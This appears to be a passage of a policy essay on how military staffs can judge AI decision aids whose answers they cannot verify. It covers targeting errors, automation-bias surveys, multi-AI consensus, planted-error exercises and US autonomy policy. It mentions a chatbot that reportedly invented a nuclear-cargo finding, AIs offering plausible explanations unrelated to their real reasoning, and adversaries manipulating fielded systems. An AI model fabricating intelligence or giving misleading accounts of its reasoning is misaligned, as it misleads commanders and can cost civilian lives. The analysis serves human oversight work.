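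One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Accounts also differ on how the error arose. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a reader can expose an invented cargo by looking at the manifest, but may need an engineer to recognise that a real item on it, such as a pump or a valve, has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

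The boarding party could have checked the machine's answer by opening the cargo, but that would have been dangerous. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

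## How commanders could judge answers they cannot check

Somebody could have found out that the building in Minab was a school, or compared the report about the Chinese ship with the ship's manifest. Military staffs can put questions like these to a chatbot, but they can also ask it whether an enemy general will attack on Friday, or which of two campaign plans would lead to fewer deaths. Nobody can look up those answers, so commanders need some other way to judge them.

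### Five tasks in a headquarters

The table sorts five common tasks by what a staff could compare a machine's answer with. The entries are rough because much depends on the terrain and the enemy.

| Task | Possible check | Before acting? | Afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a vehicle | A second sensor, a scout's report | Often, given a few minutes | Usually, if someone can inspect it |
| Confirm what a building is used for now | Recent images, public records, local people | Usually, given hours or days | Often, but only if someone investigates |
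| Plan supplies | Stocks, distances, past consumption | The sums, but not the demand | Shortages show, waste may not |
| Predict what an enemy intends | Intercepts, troop movements | Seldom with certainty | Sometimes, from what the enemy does |
| Choose a campaign plan | War games, other planners' opinions | No | Only for the plan the commander chose |

Whether an answer can be checked is a separate matter from how much time a commander has. Guards can usually identify a vehicle by looking more closely, but a truck speeding towards a checkpoint may give them only ten seconds. Planners may have six weeks to work on a campaign plan, but no amount of study will reveal how the campaign would end. Because the guards can't have more time, the aid has to be tested on similar trucks beforehand, and the commander has to decide in advance what the guards may do based on an unconfirmed label.

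Staffs can also check some parts of an answer and not others. An aid might calculate that 300 vehicles, each burning 200 litres a day for five days, need 300,000 litres of fuel. Anyone can check the multiplication, but staffs cannot check the 200-litre figure in advance, because consumption depends on the roads and on how hard the enemy fights. If each vehicle burns 300 litres a day, the fuel will run out on the fourth day.

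A campaign plan contains dozens of such parts, and checking them is more useful for exposing a bad plan than for confirming a good one. If a staff finds that a bridge on the route can't carry a 60-tonne tank, it has a good reason to reject the plan. But even when every bridge is sound, the staff still doesn't know whether the enemy will react as the plan assumes.

### Puzzles and mysteries

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, divides military uses of AI along similar lines. When a model classifies vehicles, operators may not know at the time whether it is right, but they can in principle find out, and engineers can retrain it if it is wrong. With plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, nobody can know the truth in advance, and people may still dispute it afterwards. A plan may fail despite being the best one available,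 or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data.

Pfaff borrows the terms "puzzle" and "mystery" from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data or computing power can often bring people closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, so people need another way to judge a response to it.

Pfaff counts enemy intent as a mystery, which seems only partly right. If the enemy general has already signed the order to attack, a right answer exists, but the staff doesn't have access to it. If the general hasn't decided, there is no answer yet. In either case, the staff can ask the machine for a forecast they can score later, such as "the brigade will cross the river by Friday", rather than a statement they can't score, such as "the enemy is losing confidence".

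Choosing a campaign plan is much closer to a true mystery, because nobody sees what the rejected plans would have done. The result is also weak evidence of whether the chosen plan was sound. Suppose sound plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and poor ones 40 per cent, because luck and the enemy matter so much. A commander who thinks an aid is equally likely to produce sound plans or poor ones should, after one success, put the chance that its plans are sound at only 60 per cent. Few commanders run enough campaigns to get above 95 per cent, which would take eight successes in a row.

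### What soldiers and officers trust

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people take advice on one of the checkable tasks. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected how they responded.

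If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could take them from trusting it too little to trusting it too much. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The experimenters also measured experience with AI rather than assigning it, so people who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education.

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and described the results for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The officers read about a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent in which US forces used a new AI technology. Each officer saw nine versions of the scenario, which varied nine features of the technology, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5.

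Officers trusted the machine more when a person supervised it, when its purpose was not lethal, and when it seldom misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it reduced civilian deaths, protected friendly troops or contributed more to the mission, and when its use complied with international law. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. A lack of oversight lowered officers' trust even when they read that China or Russia was adopting such systems too.

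A month later, nearly 500 officer cadets took the same survey. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with a machine that misidentified targets, particularly when it contributed most to the mission.

Lushenko warns that the officers were a convenience sample and don't represent the US military. The scenarios also stated how accurate the machine was, whereas a real commander has to find out or guess. The survey therefore shows what officers would like to know about a machine, but not whether their trust would match its actual performance. For a campaign plan, there may be no accuracy figure to put in the scenario.

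### Plans that several AIs agree on

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect AI to propose strategies that are better than any human's and that no human understands. They compare the commander to General Sherman, who in 1863 thought Grant's plan to take Vicksburg was reckless. Grant cut loose from his supply lines and took the city. Hill and Blair argue that the more original an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be to follow. They doubt that explanations will help, because an AI can give a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached the plan.

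Hill and Blair propose instead that several independently developed AIs work on the same problem. A recommendation reaches the commander only if the AIs agree on it; otherwise, people step in to find out why they differ. Hill and Blair take the idea from field artillery, where crews fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance.

The artillery rule works because the two calculations can go wrong separately. If one crew makes an arithmetic mistake, the answers will differ. But if somebody gives both crews the wrong coordinates, their answers will match and the shells will land in the wrong place. Two AIs that read the same outdated target database would likewise agree on a wrong answer. Language models from different companies also tend to make the same errors.

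Gunners can also see how far the first shell lands from the target and correct their aim. Hill and Blair liken this to disagreement between AIs, which they think can reveal bias or faulty data. But when two AIs disagree, a commander can see only how far apart their answers are, and both may be far from the truth.

A harder problem is that agreement among AIs tends to filter out the plans that Hill and Blair most want to save. If a brilliant plan is one that few planners would think of, several AIs are unlikely to all propose it. Similarly, three orthodox generals in 1863 would probably have agreed with Sherman. Suppose each of three AIs independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding such a plan. The chance that at least one finds it is 49 per cent, but the chance that all three do is less than 1 per cent.

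Commanders could have one AI propose a plan and others look for faults in it. They might find that a road floods in April, or that the plan uses the same battalion twice on one day. People can check objections like these, even if they can't follow the reasoning that produced the plan. The AIs might still reject a brilliant plan for being unorthodox, so the commander would have to read their objections and not just count how many AIs object.

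The usefulness of Hill and Blair's method also depends on why the AIs disagree. If one has a newer photograph of a bridge, an officer can look at the photograph, but if they disagree about whether the enemy will surrender when surrounded, the officer only adds another opinion. The method is therefore most useful for puzzles, where a right answer exists and independent mistakes are likely to show up as differences, although Hill and Blair's argument for it is about mysteries.

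### Judging the whole staff by how it adapts

Pfaff would stop asking whether the model's answer is right and ask whether people, machines, data and procedures together fit the situation they are in. This has three parts:

- Representation: whether the system picks up relevant information and presents it clearly, without overloading people.
- Inference: whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the situation and help people decide what to do.
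- Adaptation: whether decisions come in time, and whether feedback leads people to revise their picture of the situation.

Commanders would judge all three after each round of decisions and watch for signs that the staff's understanding was drifting from events. Pfaff compares the result to an animal's trust in its senses. A predator needs to catch only enough of what it chases to survive.

This proposal is useful because a commander can observe how a staff behaves when it is wrong, even on questions with no right answer. In an exercise, the machine might predict that the enemy will hold a bridge, and at six in the morning a drone might film the defenders leaving. One staff might change its plan by seven, while another explains the film away and doesn't change its plan until noon. The commander can see that the slower staff has a problem without knowing which plan was best.

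Pfaff gives no thresholds for good or bad fit, so two commanders could judge the same staff differently. The test for inference is also risky because it relies on plausibility and coherence, which lead people to accept wrong answers from chatbots. A staff that judges its explanations this way may reward them for being fluent. Times like those in the bridge example are harder to dispute than judgments of plausibility.

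Adapting also requires a second chance, so Pfaff's approach suits a long series of correctable decisions much better than a single irreversible one. A supply officer who underestimates fuel on Monday can send more on Tuesday, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The predator loses only a meal when it misses, whereas a commander's mistake can kill people who had no part in the fighting.

### Records, planted errors and labels

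A more cautious approach is to expand a machine's role one task at a time, as it builds up a record on each. By the rule of three, about 60 checked answers without a mistake rule out an error rate above 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A unit could collect 60 vehicle identifications in an afternoon's exercise, but a staff checking four predictions of enemy behaviour a month would need 15 months. It could never collect 60 checked campaign plans, so under this approach a machine would not be allowed to choose one.

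The Pentagon has a similar rule for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally requires fresh approval for an already approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially, so in effect trust has to be established again when the old record no longer applies.

An aid's track record can also stop predicting its performance once the enemy has studied the machine. An aid that has identified 60 tanks correctly may fail on the first wooden decoy built to fool it. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that an adversary might go further and manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths so that allies would close their bases to US forces.

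Exercises with planted errors test the people instead of the machine. The organisers slip known mistakes into an aid's output and count how many the staff catches. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, the result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain:

Real errors still hidden ≈ real errors found × (planted errors missed ÷ planted errors found)

Say the organisers plant 20 errors and the staff finds 12 of them, along with 9 real ones. About 9 × 8/12 = 6 real errors probably remain. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is loose, because the staff's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The method also works only with errors that somebody knows are wrong. Organisers can add a school to a list of barracks, but they can't plant a wrong judgement about an enemy's courage unless they have scripted how the enemy behaves.

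Labels on AI-written intelligence would address another weakness of standard reports, which is that readers may be unable to tell where the claims came from. A single "AI-assisted" stamp would help at first, but once nearly every report carried it, it would no longer separate the doubtful reports from the rest. A more useful label would accompany each claim and show its source, who last checked it against that source, and when. A reader could then see that a claim about nuclear parts came from a chatbot and that no one had checked it against the manifest.

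Such labels can show that the facts behind a prediction of enemy intent are sound. Inferring intent from those facts is still a judgement, and the label should show whether a person or a machine made it.

### The objection from speed

All of these measures take time. Hill and Blair argue that a commander who rejects an AI's baffling advice risks defeat by an enemy who accepts it, and that human supervisors won't keep pace if war becomes as fast as some people predict. They cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that AI handles information faster than any human team can, but warns that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in conditions unlike those they trained on.

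The usual reply is that speed without checking also produces mistakes faster. Which side of this argument is right depends on what a mistake costs. Imagine that a fast army makes 100 decisions a day and gets 90 per cent right, while a slower one makes 60 and gets 97 per cent right. Each right decision gains one point:

| Points lost per wrong decision | Fast army's daily score | Slow army's daily score |
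|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 49 |
| 20 | −110 | 22 |

The fast army does better as long as a wrong decision does less than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. This comparison leaves out the possibility that the slow army loses so badly in the first hour that it makes no further decisions. That could happen to a ship under missile attack, where waiting is itself a mistake, but it is unlikely when the decision is whether to strike a building that will still be there tomorrow. A campaign plan usually takes long enough that an extra day of argument does little harm. Pfaff argues that armies can easily measure whether they decide faster but not whether they decide better, which may tempt them to pursue speed for its own sake.

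The speed objection is therefore strongest for quick identifications, a task on which engineers can also test a machine thousands of times beforehand. The objection is a much weaker reason to accept an unexplained campaign plan, since testing is weakest for such plans and commanders usually have more time.

An army can also decide in advance what to do when a machine produces recommendations faster than officers can review them. Twelve officers who spend 15 minutes on each recommendation can review 48 an hour. If the machine produces 200 an hour, either 152 must wait or each review must shrink to 3.6 minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for keeping the speed and scale of military systems within what their users can mentally handle, so the machine would have to wait. Hill and Blair would reject this as a general rule because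 it holds the machine to human speed. A limit could reasonably apply to planned strikes but not to missile defence.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The panel was not neutral, because Human Rights Watch and Amnesty campaign for limits on autonomous weapons. But the witnesses' warning is consistent with the experiments in which pilots had the final say over an engine and still shut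 it down on a false alarm.

### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

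NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official as saying that the directive has always kept a human operator "in the loop". The 2023 text is looser, because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and it does not specify how much human judgement is appropriate.

The directive's current status is less certain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The directive was evidently still in force in June, when the official cited it and President Trump ordered an update. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and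 to draw up standard testing methods. The new directive was due within 90 days, by 3 September, so it may since have replaced the 2023 version.

The directive's scope matters more for decision aids than its wording, because it covers only weapon systems, and software that recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would probably still leave out aids that only predict intentions or draft campaign plans, although such predictions and plans are the answers officers are least able to check.

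A draft defence bill would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved it in June. The bill would write the phrase about human judgement into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could be valuable because people otherwise hear mostly about errors that end in disaster. But the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

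According to NOTUS, the bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, which would cover at least some planning aids. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have the central role in decisions about force.

Written rules may change little by themselves. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also hard to enforce because the directive has never clearly defined it, and NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't spell out what that judgment would look like either.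 An officer who only glanced at a machine's recommendation before approving it could therefore claim to have exercised appropriate judgment.
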